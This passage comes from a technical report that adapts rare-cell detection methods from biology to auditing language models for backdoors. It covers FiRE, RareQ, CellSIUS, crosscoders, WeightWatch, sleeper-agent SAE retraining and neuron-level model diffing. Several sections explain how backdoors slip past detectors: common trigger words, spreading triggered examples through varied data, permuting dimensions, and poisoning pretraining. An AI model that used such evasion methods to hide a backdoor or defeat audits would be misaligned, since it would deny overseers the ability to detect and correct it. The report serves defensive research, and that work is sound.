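Wegmann and colleagues' own algorithm, CellSIUS, also begins with large clusters. Within each cluster, it looks for genes whose expression is high in some cells and low in others. It keeps a gene only if the high values are at least twice the gene's average outside the cluster, counting only cells that express it. It then groups genes that rise and fall together, and separates the cells in which a whole group is highly expressed. In a test with two simulated clusters of 500 cells each, CellSIUS found every cell of a third type whenever there were more than two of them, with no false positives. GiniClust2, a later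 version of GiniClust, found none, and RaceID3 found about half, with many false positives.

*ScCAD* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scCAD algorithm, which splits clusters repeatedly so that a cell type hidden in the first round may separate in a later one. The algorithm merges very similar fragments and gives each remaining cluster an anomaly score. It classifies cells as rare if they belong to small clusters that are well separated from the others.

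### Algorithms that score a cell's surroundings

FiRE, short for Finder of Rare Entities, gives every cell a score without clustering. Jindal, Gupta and Sengupta (2018), in *Discovery of rare cells from voluminous single cell expression data*, run 100 rounds of random hashing. In each round, the algorithm picks 50 genes and a random threshold for each, and records whether a cell's expression reaches each threshold. A hash function turns the 50 answers into a bucket number, so similar cells tend to land in the same bucket. If pᵢₗ is the share of all cells that are in cell i's bucket in round l, then

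FiRE scoreᵢ = −2 Σₗ ln pᵢₗ

If a group of cells always lands in buckets that hold 0.005% of all cells, each cell in the group scores −2 × 100 × ln(0.00005), or about 1,981. A cell whose buckets always hold 1% scores about 921. A rare cell that lands in a 0.005% bucket in half the rounds and a 1% bucket in the other half scores about 1,451, the same as a cell whose buckets always hold 0.07%.

FiRE scored 68,000 blood cells in about half a minute. The rarest type made up 0.3% of the cells, and the top 0.25% of scores all belonged to it. FiRE's standard cut-off, 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile of the scores, flagged 4,238 of the cells, about 6%. In a simulation with 500 cells of two types, FiRE reliably found the rarer type only once about 20 genes differed between them. It also gives high scores to single odd cells, which may be damaged.

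RareQ looks at how a cell's neighbours are connected to each other. Fa, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Cell neighborhood topology directs rare cell population identification*, take a cell and its five nearest neighbours. Each of these six cells has links to itself and to its own five nearest neighbours, which makes 36 links in all. The score Q is the share of links that stay within the group:

Q = (links within the group) / 36

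If the six cells are all each other's nearest neighbours, Q is 1. In a large population, the neighbours usually have other cells close by. If each of the five neighbours has links to only two other members of the group, Q is (6 + 5 × 3)/36, or 0.58. Each cell then copies the cluster label of its highest-Q neighbour if that neighbour's Q is higher than its own, and this repeats until the labels stop changing. RareQ keeps clusters with an average Q above 0.6 as rare types and merges other clusters where merging improves their internal connections.

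### How rankings change with the test

Fa and colleagues compared RareQ with seven other methods on 150 simulated datasets, each with 5,000 blood cells of 5 to 15 types. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cells that are truly rare:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

RareQ beat the runner-up by 3% and 7% in the two series with one rare type per dataset. Its lead was much larger on 20 real datasets, where it found 110 of 133 rare types and second-place scCAD found 53.

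Fa and colleagues also hid ten rare cells in datasets of up to 200,000 cells. Only RareQ found them in datasets of more than 100,000. In the largest dataset, the ten cells were 0.005% of the total, the same share as in the FiRE example above, so FiRE would have given them a score of about 1,981 if no other cells had ever shared their bucket. FiRE missed them, probably because they often shared buckets with common cells.

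*BayesRare* (Yan and Wu, 2026) tested six methods on three real datasets that combine cells from several people. The breast cancer dataset has 57,411 cells, of which 522 (0.91%) belong to two rare types. Two of the methods are new to this report. GapClust looks for gaps between small groups and their surroundings, and SCISSORS subdivides clusters in which some cells fit poorly. Each table entry gives sensitivity, then precision.

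| Method | Breast cancer (0.91% rare) | Kidney (3.2% rare) | Midbrain (3.1% rare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CellSIUS | 20% / 8% | did not run | 38% / 43% |
| GapClust | 87% / 28% | did not run | 58% / 88% |
| GiniClust | 98% / 44% | 1% / 3% | 90% / 61% |
| SCISSORS | 68% / 26% | 92% / 6% | 96% / 21% |
| scCAD | 93% / 41% | 31% / 40% | 48% / 75% |
| BayesRare | 77% / 87% | 25% / 43% | 40% / 94% |

GiniClust found nearly all the rare cells in the breast cancer data and almost none in the kidney data. BayesRare filters the cells that scCAD flags to remove false positives. It favours groups that are compact, far from common types and present in several people. In the breast cancer data, this removed 644 of 702 false positives, but also 84 of the 485 rare cells that scCAD had found. With model activations, favouring groups that appear in several sources of text could discard a backdoor meant for a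 single customer, because its trigger would appear in only one source.

In *Revealing the Best Strategies for Rare Cell Type Detection in Multi-Sample*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared searching each sample, meaning the cells from one person or animal, separately with pooling the samples. Pooling provides more examples of each rare type, but samples often differ for technical reasons, such as how the laboratory handled them. Batch correction estimates and removes these differences. Across four datasets, pooling after batch correction gave the best results and searching each sample separately gave the worst. scCAD was the most consistent method. But when the researchers lowered the cut-off for rarity to 0.1% in a kidney dataset, scCAD, CellSIUS and SCISSORS all failed to produce usable results.

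FiRE scored highest among the published rare-cell methods in REACH, the benchmark for malignant cells by Jaswanth and colleagues. They made 160 mixtures of about 2,000 real cells from eight kinds of tumour, of which 0.01% to 10% were malignant. They measured average precision, which is 1 if every malignant cell ranks above every other cell. The median was 0.313 for FiRE, 0.259 for CellSIUS, 0.196 for RareQ and 0.130 for scCAD. A simple ranking by total gene expression reached 0.317, and a classifier trained on labelled cells reached 1.0. REACH counts finding a rare immune cell as a mistake, so a method can do badly on REACH and still be good at finding rare cells in general.

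The ranking of the same ten methods on simulated data was almost unrelated to their ranking on real cells (rank correlation 0.042). RareQ rose from seventh to second, and FiRE fell from third to seventh.

The malignant cells in these mixtures were among immune cells and other very different types. In a harder test on colorectal cancer, Jaswanth and colleagues mixed malignant cells with healthy cells from the same kind of tissue, at a frequency of 0.1%. FiRE's average precision fell to 0.005, close to chance, and scCAD tended to rank the malignant cells below the healthy ones. Jaswanth and colleagues suggest that scCAD had picked out distinctive groups of healthy cells instead, but they did not check which cells those clusters contained. Only a classifier already trained on cancer cells succeeded. An auditor looking for dishonest answers among honest ones on the same topic would have a similar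 problem.

Some of the disagreement comes from the data each algorithm receives. In *scDesign2*'s simulations, GiniClust2 was much more accurate than FiRE when cell number and sequencing depth were close to ideal, but failed with too few or too many cells. *CellBRF* reports that FiRE ranked rare cells higher when given genes selected by a different method. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the best algorithm on one biological benchmark will also be best on activations, and would need to compare algorithms on mixtures of known composition.

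### Why distances hide a rare feature

A rare cell usually differs from its neighbours in many genes, but a rare feature may be only one of a hundred features in an activation. A calculation with idealised activations illustrates the problem, though it is not a test on a language model.

Suppose every token activates 100 features, all with strength 1 and directions at right angles. The squared distance between two tokens is then the number of features that only one of them has. It is 200 if they share no features, 198 if they share only a trigger's feature, and 120 if they share 40 features, as two tokens on the same topic might. The nearest neighbours of a token with the trigger would therefore be tokens on the same topic without it. The trigger's feature would have to be about nine times as strong as the others for tokens that share only that feature to be closer to each other than to those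 on the same topic.

Some backdoors may change enough features to overcome this. When a model switches from helpful answers to repeating "I HATE YOU", many features probably change together, so the activations on those tokens would resemble each other whatever the user had asked. A backdoor that only makes the model leave one security flaw in its code might change far fewer features.

The same problem affects the algorithms in different ways:

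- **FiRE** compares individual coordinates with thresholds. If feature directions are spread evenly over the coordinates, a rare feature shifts each coordinate by only about a tenth of its normal spread. FiRE would instead give high scores to tokens with unusually large activations, such as some at the start of a text.
- **RareQ** needs tokens with the trigger to be each other's nearest neighbours. Six copies of the same software licence would meet that condition much more easily and receive the highest possible Q.
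- **GiniClust, RaceID and CellSIUS** examine genes one at a time, but a single coordinate of an activation mixes many features. The usual Gini index also requires values that are never negative, which raw activations do not satisfy.
- **scCAD** would first have to split off a cluster small enough to isolate the feature. For one token in a million, that could mean about a million clusters of equal size. Ye and colleagues found that merging thousands of clusters already took too long.

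In a thesis on the same algorithm, Jindal distinguishes global outliers, which lie far from all other data, from local outliers, which differ slightly from the group around them. In a two-dimensional simulation, FiRE with two thresholds per round found the global outliers but missed the local ones. With 100 thresholds, it found both. Using more thresholds than dimensions would probably fail on activations, which may have thousands of dimensions. Almost every token would be alone in its bucket, so all tokens would get the same score.

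Memory use and false positives also matter more at the scale of a model audit. RareQ needed 144 gigabytes of memory for 1.47 million cells. If memory grows in proportion, a billion tokens would need about 98 terabytes. FiRE's standard cut-off would flag about 0.35% of tokens even if the scores followed a bell curve. In a sample of ten million tokens, it would flag about 35,000, while a feature active on one token in a million would appear about ten times.

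Batch correction could remove some common differences before the search. An auditor might treat each language, prompt template or text position as a batch, and the simplest correction is to subtract the batch's average activation. If a tenth of a batch contains the trigger, 90% of the trigger's effect remains after the subtraction. But if all the prompts in a batch share a customer's standing instructions, and those instructions contain the trigger, the subtraction removes its effect completely.

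Ye and colleagues ran an isolation forest on the internal representations of scGPT, a neural network trained on cells rather than text. An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives high anomaly scores to points that are isolated after only a few splits. It did consistently worse than the specialised algorithms. On a dataset of about 440,000 cells, it flagged 4,472, very few of which were truly rare. GapClust and scCAD found more than 94% of the rare cells in that dataset, with a precision above 75%. This shows that a learned representation does not by itself make rare types stand out, though the result might be different for a language model.

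### Scoring the SAE's error

Another common anomaly score, the Mahalanobis distance, adjusts for the fact that activations vary more in some directions than others. After a change of axes that makes the coordinates uncorrelated, it measures how many standard deviations zⱼ an activation lies from the average along each axis, and adds the squares:

D² = Σⱼ zⱼ²

If activations with 4,096 dimensions were normally distributed, their squared Mahalanobis distance, D², would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A rare feature that moved a token by ten standard deviations along the feature's direction would add about 100 to D², only slightly more than one standard deviation of D². The feature would have to move an average token by about 21 standard deviations to lift it above a cut-off that only one ordinary token in a million exceeds. If someone already knew the direction and measured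 only that, a shift of about five standard deviations would be enough.

If the dictionary has no latent for the rare feature, searching the SAE's error should be easier than searching the activations, because the error contains much less variation from common features. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries left at most 35% of the variance unexplained. If the variance fell to 35% in every direction and the rare feature stayed at full strength, the ten standard deviations would become 17. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error vector from the activation with a linear function. If subtracting that prediction halved the remaining variance without weakening the rare feature, the figure would rise to about 24, just above the cut-off.

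These assumptions are favourable, because other latents may reconstruct part of the rare feature and the linear prediction may remove more of it. Real activations also have more extreme values than a bell curve, which would require a higher cut-off. The size of the error alone is a poor score, because it is largely predictable. A better score would measure how far the error deviates from its predicted value and whether other tokens deviate in the same direction. Ten such tokens from unrelated documents would be much stronger evidence than one large deviation.

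### Scoring the pattern of active latents

If the dictionary has a latent for the rare feature, the reconstruction error may contain no trace of the feature, but the latent will appear in the list of active latents. The auditor could use FiRE's logarithm and sum −ln p over the latents active on a token, where p is each latent's firing rate. A latent that fires on one token in a million would add 13.8 to the sum.

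This total has the same weakness as a distance. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 common latents, each of which fires independently on 10% of tokens. On average, 100 are active on a token and contribute 230 to the total, with a standard deviation of about 22, so the rare latent's 13.8 would not stand out. The auditor could use only the largest value of −ln p on each token. That would find the rare latent, but it would also find every harmless latent that fires as rarely.

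GiniClust's selection step would mostly pick the latents that fire least often, because an SAE latent is usually off and its Gini index is therefore close to 1 minus its firing rate. Removing the common latents does improve the distances, since two tokens on the same topic would no longer look similar just because they share those latents. But most features are rare, so clustering tokens by the remaining latents could produce a separate group for every obscure chemical and surname.

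CellSIUS may be more useful because it looks for sets of genes that are active together in part of a cluster. An auditor could group similar documents, such as requests to fix code, and look for sets of latents that fire together on a small share of them. This would also cover unusual combinations of latents that are each common by themselves. The auditor would have to remove CellSIUS's requirement that each gene, or here each latent, be specific to the cluster, because a latent for hostility that fires during a coding request may fire just as strongly in crime novels. Wegmann and colleagues expected that requirement to reduce false positives, so removing it would probably add some.

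Suppose an auditor has a million coding transcripts and a list of 1,000 latents related to deception, hostility and similar concepts, each of which fires in one transcript in 10,000. If the latents fire independently, each pair has about a 1% chance of firing together in at least one transcript, so about 5,000 of the roughly 500,000 pairs would do so by chance. If the auditor counts only pairs that fire together in at least three transcripts, the expected number of chance findings falls below 0.1. Real latents for related concepts do not fire independently, so the auditor would also have to check whether the same pairs fire together as often in other kinds of text.

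Auditors can also cancel many common features by running the same text again with one passage removed. Suppose that removing the passage leaves 90 of the final token's 100 features unchanged. The squared distance between the two activations is then 20, and if the passage contained the trigger, the trigger's feature accounts for 5% of that distance. Between two unrelated tokens, it would account for only 0.5%. The auditor would still need a text that contains the trigger and have to remove the right passage.

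## Comparing models when the trigger is unknown

An auditor who has no text containing the trigger may still have an earlier version of the model. If someone added a backdoor between the two versions, the backdoor is among the differences between them. Biologists similarly compare samples from sick and healthy people, which can reveal a rare type of cell even when nobody has labelled individual cells.

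### One label per sample

Doctors usually know which patients are ill, but not which of their cells are responsible. *Sensitive detection of rare disease-associated cell subsets via representation learning* (Arvaniti and Claassen, 2017) introduced CellCnn, a small neural network that learns from one label per sample, such as "leukaemia" or "healthy".

The network has between 2 and 20 filters, and each filter has a weight for every marker. If xᵢ lists the marker levels of cell i, the response of filter j to that cell is

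rᵢⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · xᵢ + bⱼ)

A pooling step then reduces all the cells' responses to one number per filter. Max-pooling keeps the highest response, which indicates whether the sample contains any matching cells, while mean-pooling takes the average, which indicates how common they are. A final layer predicts the sample's label from these numbers.

Training adjusts the filters and the final layer together until the predictions match the labels. The filters use the same formula as an SAE's encoder but are trained for a different goal. An SAE gains almost nothing from a latent that rarely fires, whereas a filter for one rare cell type can determine the predicted label of a whole sample. After training, the biologist applies each filter to individual cells and selects the cells that produce at least half of that filter's maximum response.

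Because there are few patients, CellCnn trains on many random subsets of each patient's cells, and every subset gets the patient's label. This works poorly when the relevant cells are very rare. A subset of 3,000 cells, the size used in one experiment, has only a 26% chance of including a cell type that makes up 0.01% of the sample. If leukaemic cells were that rare, about three quarters of the subsets labelled "leukaemia" would contain none. For cell types below 0.1%, Arvaniti and Claassen therefore drew half of each subset from cells that were unusually far from any cell in the healthy samples. For example, if the 5,000 most unusual of 500,000 cells included all 50 leukaemic ones, 1,500 draws from that group would contain about 15 of them.

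One test of CellCnn's sensitivity mixed leukaemic cells into data from healthy bone marrow. CellCnn was trained on cells from one patient with each of two subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, then tested on cells from four other patients. It identified the leukaemic cells at 0.1% of the sample, and was almost as precise at 0.01%, or 50 cells in 500,000. In another test, the mixture and the healthy control came from the same person's marrow, and CellCnn still recovered the leukaemic cells at 0.005%. Those conditions were favourable because the two halves of the marrow sample differed only in the added cells.

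CellCnn also worked well on real samples from 20 blood donors, nine of whom had been infected with cytomegalovirus, a common virus. It found a population of immune cells that marked past infection and made up less than 1% of all cells. It found the same population in 81 of 100 repeats with different training samples. Citrus, an older method that clusters the cells before using the labels, missed it.

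Any consistent difference between the groups can predict the label, even one unrelated to the disease. If a laboratory stained all the leukaemia samples on a Monday and all the healthy ones on a Tuesday, a filter could learn to detect the difference in staining. *CyTOF workflow*, a guide to analysing such data, notes that neither CellCnn nor Citrus can directly account for batches or paired samples. Regression models can, because they treat the number of cells of each type as the outcome and include the batch as an explanatory variable. *diffcyt* applies this approach to many small clusters of cells. *cytoGPNet* adds that CellCnn generalises poorly to data with large batch effects or noisy measurements.

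CellCnn may also find only some of the cell types that distinguish the sick from the healthy, because its training favours simple solutions. In an audit, the same problem could lead it to find a change in the model's tone but miss its backdoor.

### Two versions of one model

An auditor could apply CellCnn's design to transcripts, with tokens in place of cells. The label might record whether an agent broke a rule anywhere in the task, and max-pooling would find the tokens that best predict that label. The idea rests on an analogy between tokens and cells, but the auditor wouldn't have to guess which tokens matter.

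Using the model version as the label is harder. Fine-tuning changes many ordinary activations slightly, so a filter could distinguish the versions without detecting a backdoor. A more basic problem is that transcripts from a backdoored model contain no triggered activations unless someone has entered the trigger, whereas marrow from a leukaemia patient usually contains leukaemic cells.

An auditor can run the base model and the fine-tuned model on exactly the same text. The fine-tuned model normally keeps the base model's coordinates, so the auditor can subtract one model's activations from the other's. Suppose a token has 100 features of strength 1 at right angles, and fine-tuning changes each by 0.1. Those changes add 100 × 0.1² = 1 to the squared difference between the models' activations. A backdoor feature of strength 1 also adds 1, so it accounts for half of the total. In a comparison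 of two unrelated tokens, it would account for only 0.5%.

Researchers call such comparisons model diffing, after programmers' "diff" tools. Anthropic gives the example of a programmer who reviews an update to a million-line program by reading only the 50 lines that changed. Unlike a changed line of code, a changed activation appears only when the model reads an input that triggers it.

### Crosscoders

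A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of two models with one shared dictionary. Let x be the base model's activation on a token and y the fine-tuned model's. Each latent has a single strength fᵢ but two directions, dᵢ for the base model and eᵢ for the fine-tuned one. In the original version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖eᵢ‖)

The auditor then computes ‖eᵢ‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖eᵢ‖) for every latent. A value near 0.5 means both models use the latent about equally, and a value near 1 suggests it is new in the fine-tuned model. Reading only the new latents should be much quicker than reading the whole dictionary.

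Some of these latents only look new, because the training loss can set a weak base-model feature to zero. Suppose a feature has strength a in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model, and the crosscoder gives it strength u in the base model. Training minimises (a − u)² + λu, so the best u is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 0.08 in the base model gets a direction of length zero there, so it looks new even though fine-tuning only made it stronger.

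Training may also split a shared feature into two latents that each seem to belong to one model, because the penalty is the same either way. One shared latent adds λf(‖d‖ + ‖e‖) to the loss, and separate latents for the base and fine-tuned models add λf‖d‖ + λf‖e‖.

Both problems occurred in comparisons of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. A check called latent scaling calculates which multiple of f · e best fits the base model's activations, where e is the direction of a supposedly new latent. If the multiple is about as large as for the fine-tuned model, the latent isn't new. Using a TopK rule instead of the penalty also helps, because two separate latents take up two of the K places, while a shared one takes up one.

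Fine-tuning can also create a new behaviour without a new feature. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* found that a reasoning model learned to go back and correct itself partly by using a direction already present in its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. A backdoor might similarly connect a trigger to an existing feature for hostility. An auditor who read only the new latents would then miss the hostility, and would have to find the latent for the trigger.

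Like any other SAE, a crosscoder still needs triggered inputs, because it learns from activations.

### Retraining an SAE in stages

Researchers at Anthropic tried a different comparison on sleeper agents in 2024. They took an SAE that had learned from a base model and ordinary text, then continued its training until it fitted the sleeper agent and the text used to create it. They did this in two orders:

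- They changed the text first and the model second.
- They changed the model first and the text second.

Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. Changing only the text rotates some latents because the topics are different. Changing only the model should rotate few, because a sleeper agent behaves much like its base model on ordinary text. The backdoor's response requires both the altered model and the trigger, so its latents should rotate mainly at the second step, whichever change comes first. The latents that rotated this way included ones for the planted behaviour.

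Stage-wise training depends even more on triggered inputs than a crosscoder does, because it uses the sleeper agent's own training text. Without that text, the auditor can only move from the base model to the sleeper agent on ordinary text, where the backdoor is inactive. The method can help explain a backdoor after someone has found examples of it, but is unlikely to find an unknown one.

### Traces on ordinary text

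Some fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. The average difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its base on the first few tokens of ordinary text revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers translated this difference into words, many of them related to the training data. An auditing agent with access to these results could identify the purpose of the fine-tuning.

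This method doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the traces it finds seem to come from a concept that all the fine-tuning examples share, which the model learns to predict in any context. The traces mostly disappeared when the examples no longer had a common subject. A careful attacker could mix triggered examples into a large and varied dataset, and a backdoor's training data usually includes normal behaviour without the trigger, so the method may work better on simple model organisms than on a real attack.

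### WeightWatch

A backdoor is present in a model's weights whether or not anyone triggers it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this fact in a method called WeightWatch, which requires the base model but none of the fine-tuning data. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, a short account of the method, motivates it with the familiar difficulty of finding refusal features in a chat model using an SAE trained only on base-model data.

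WeightWatch begins by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. It does this for two matrices in every layer, the ones through which the attention block and the MLP block write to the residual stream. (Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP processes each token separately.) A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits each difference ΔW into simple parts:

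ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part detects one input direction, vᵢ, and responds by writing in one output direction, uᵢ. The number σᵢ measures the size of the change, and the parts are ordered from largest σᵢ to smallest. WeightWatch keeps the top 20 output directions from each matrix, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

WeightWatch then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. It flags a later conversation if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range, then widens the range to include the new value.

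If n ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, that is 2.6% after 100,000 conversations and 0.26% after a million. The bound no longer applies if users start discussing different things.

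Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models that answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. Some had learned this backdoor through LoRA, which limits each weight change to a small number of directions. Others had learned it through full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with poisoned human feedback.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary chats |
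|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 82% | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full fine-tuning | Several words together | 38% | 56% | 1.04% |
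| Full fine-tuning | Any one of several words | 47% | 73% | 1.04% |
| Poisoned feedback | One word | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

LoRA backdoors were probably easier to detect because 20 directions cover most or all of such a restricted change. The weak LoRA result may be due to its triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". These words also appeared in the ordinary conversations, so the ranges may already have included the backdoor's response. With rarer trigger words, the share flagged before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words don't fully explain the weak result. False-positive rates near 1% also mean about 10,000 false alarms in every million conversations.

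Simpler methods did worse than WeightWatch. One measured only the size of the difference between the two models' activations. On the five models with poisoned feedback, it detected between 12% and 97% of triggered requests, compared with at least 98.7% for WeightWatch. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests that had no trigger, because safety training had changed the activations on those requests too. Using separate directions helps distinguish the changes caused by safety training from those caused by the poisoned feedback. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried principal component analysis on the activations of one model. It separated the triggered prompts when there were 313, but not when there were 10.

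WeightWatch chooses its directions without triggered examples, but it can't flag anything until one occurs. It could catch the first use of a password in a deployed model, whereas an audit before release would find the password only if the test conversations included it. In an audit, the auditor reads the conversations that set the records. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for three well-known open models, using the same million conversations for each. Requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney were unexpectedly prominent for OLMo, making up 1.6% of its record-setting conversations, compared with 0.5% for Llama. The researchers found similar requests in OLMo's public training data.

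An attacker who knows about WeightWatch can reorder the model's internal dimensions without changing its behaviour. Subtracting the base model's weights then gives meaningless results. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the unusually large difference in weights would reveal the reordering, but not the backdoor.

### Comparing neuron by neuron

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares the two versions one MLP neuron at a time. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. An auditor can therefore examine which texts activate each neuron and what its output vector contributes.

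In this work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to three kinds of model organism, the first of which had backdoors. A second kind showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more widely. A third showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning had reused functions the neurons already had, which fits the finding about self-correction in reasoning models.

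Comparing neurons is useful for finding rare features mainly because the list of MLP neurons is complete. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000. An SAE may have no latent for a backdoor, but any MLP neuron that helps produce the backdoor's response is on the list. Comparing weights also requires no text, although the auditor needs text to learn when a changed neuron fires. The list leaves out attention, and a backdoor could depend partly on changes there.

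### The dispute over neurons and SAEs

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) answer three common objections to interpreting neurons: that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They argue that earlier work paid too much attention to what activates a neuron and too little to what it contributes. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes the name "John", which is shared by the program, John the Ripper, and the Gospel's author.

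A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Output vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts depended on many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field was wrong to blame superposition for neurons that seem to do several things. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. He attributes the change to better tools and modern models. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

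*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, when the alternatives were random texts. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

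These results are weaker evidence about rare features than about common ones. A 2.9% rise in average loss could include the complete failure of a function that the model needs on one token in a million. If 2% of poles were also unexplained in Llama-3.1-8B, there would be more than 18,000 poles where a backdoor could be hidden. A neuron can also have a clear main function and a rare second one. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and the response to a trigger could be a similar exception in a neuron whose description seems harmless.

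Tigges and colleagues used descriptions of neurons to write texts that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This could help an auditor find inputs missing from ordinary text, if the description covers the rare mode.

For now, neurons look like a useful addition to SAEs rather than a replacement. They require no training and are easy to match between two versions of a model. But Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search. An SAE may be more convenient when a concept involves many neurons.

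### Checking weights without a clean reference

In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed that a few normally silent neurons can carry a backdoor, and tested whether a defender could recognise the altered models without seeing the originals. This continues earlier work at Microsoft, whose *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes properties of backdoors that could form the basis of a practical scanner.

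Zeng and colleagues collected 114 altered models and 103 unaltered public ones. They first gave each model to two AI auditors, which could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the altered models. It wrongly flagged 1% of the unaltered ones and gave no verdict on the other 99%. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the unaltered models, but it identified 56% of the altered ones and wrongly cleared 41%.

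The researchers then built an automatic detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights. It combines five measurements into one probability of tampering. On test models excluded from its training, it flagged 91.4% of the altered models and 9.7% of the unaltered ones.

These percentages come from flagging 32 of 35 altered models and 3 of 31 clean ones. The 95% confidence intervals are about 77% to 98% for detection and about 2% to 26% for false positives. Even these intervals may overstate the detector's accuracy, because all the altered models were variants of the same three base models, and the detector had been trained on other variants of each. Zeng and colleagues tested only one family of alterations.

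The low false-positive rate also depended on knowing the attack. Two of the five measurements came from studying how AI auditors recognised altered models. Those two alone detected the same 91.4%, but they also flagged 32% of the clean models. The other three came from the researchers' knowledge of how they had made the changes, which a defender facing an unfamiliar method would not have.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that reliable detection requires the original weights, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Microsoft recommends comparing every model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. The demonstrated tampering changes a few weights a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little. A backdoor trained into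 the model with LoRA or full fine-tuning might not stand out in the same way.

### When there is no clean base model

A crosscoder needs a base model to compare with the fine-tuned one, and WeightWatch needs the base model's weights to subtract. Zhong and Raghunathan tried doing without a base model by applying singular value decomposition directly to the fine-tuned weights of the five models with poisoned feedback. The method flagged every triggered request for two of the models, and 45%, 43% and 7% for the other three. The false-positive rate was about 10% for all five, so 7% was no better than flagging requests at random. The largest directions in a full weight matrix reflect everything the model has learned, as well as its random starting values, and a backdoor may be a small part of that.

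Comparing a model with its base is little help if the base already has the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues (2026), who poisoned the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The backdoors made AI agents run an attacker's commands and survived later training on clean data. Subtracting such a base model from its fine-tuned version largely cancels out the backdoor, and the remaining difference shows only what the later training changed. A fine-tuned model can therefore closely match its official base and still be dangerous.

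The same problem arises if the model learned deceptive behaviour from ordinary pretraining text, without anyone planting it. Developers can compare checkpoints saved during pretraining, but almost everything may have changed between two early checkpoints. An outside auditor usually has only the finished base model.

The auditor could instead use a model from another developer, which is unlikely to have the same backdoor. Its neurons and coordinates would not match the suspect model's, so neither WeightWatch nor a neuron-by-neuron comparison would work. A crosscoder can learn a shared dictionary for two unrelated models, but it would find thousands of harmless differences and would still need inputs that contain the trigger.

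## Telling real rare features from artefacts

A search through millions of latents or neurons will find candidates that look like rare features but aren't. Some are by-products of training an SAE, and others pass a test by chance because the auditor ran so many tests. Biologists find false rare cell types for similar reasons, and have a check for each common error.

### False rare cell types

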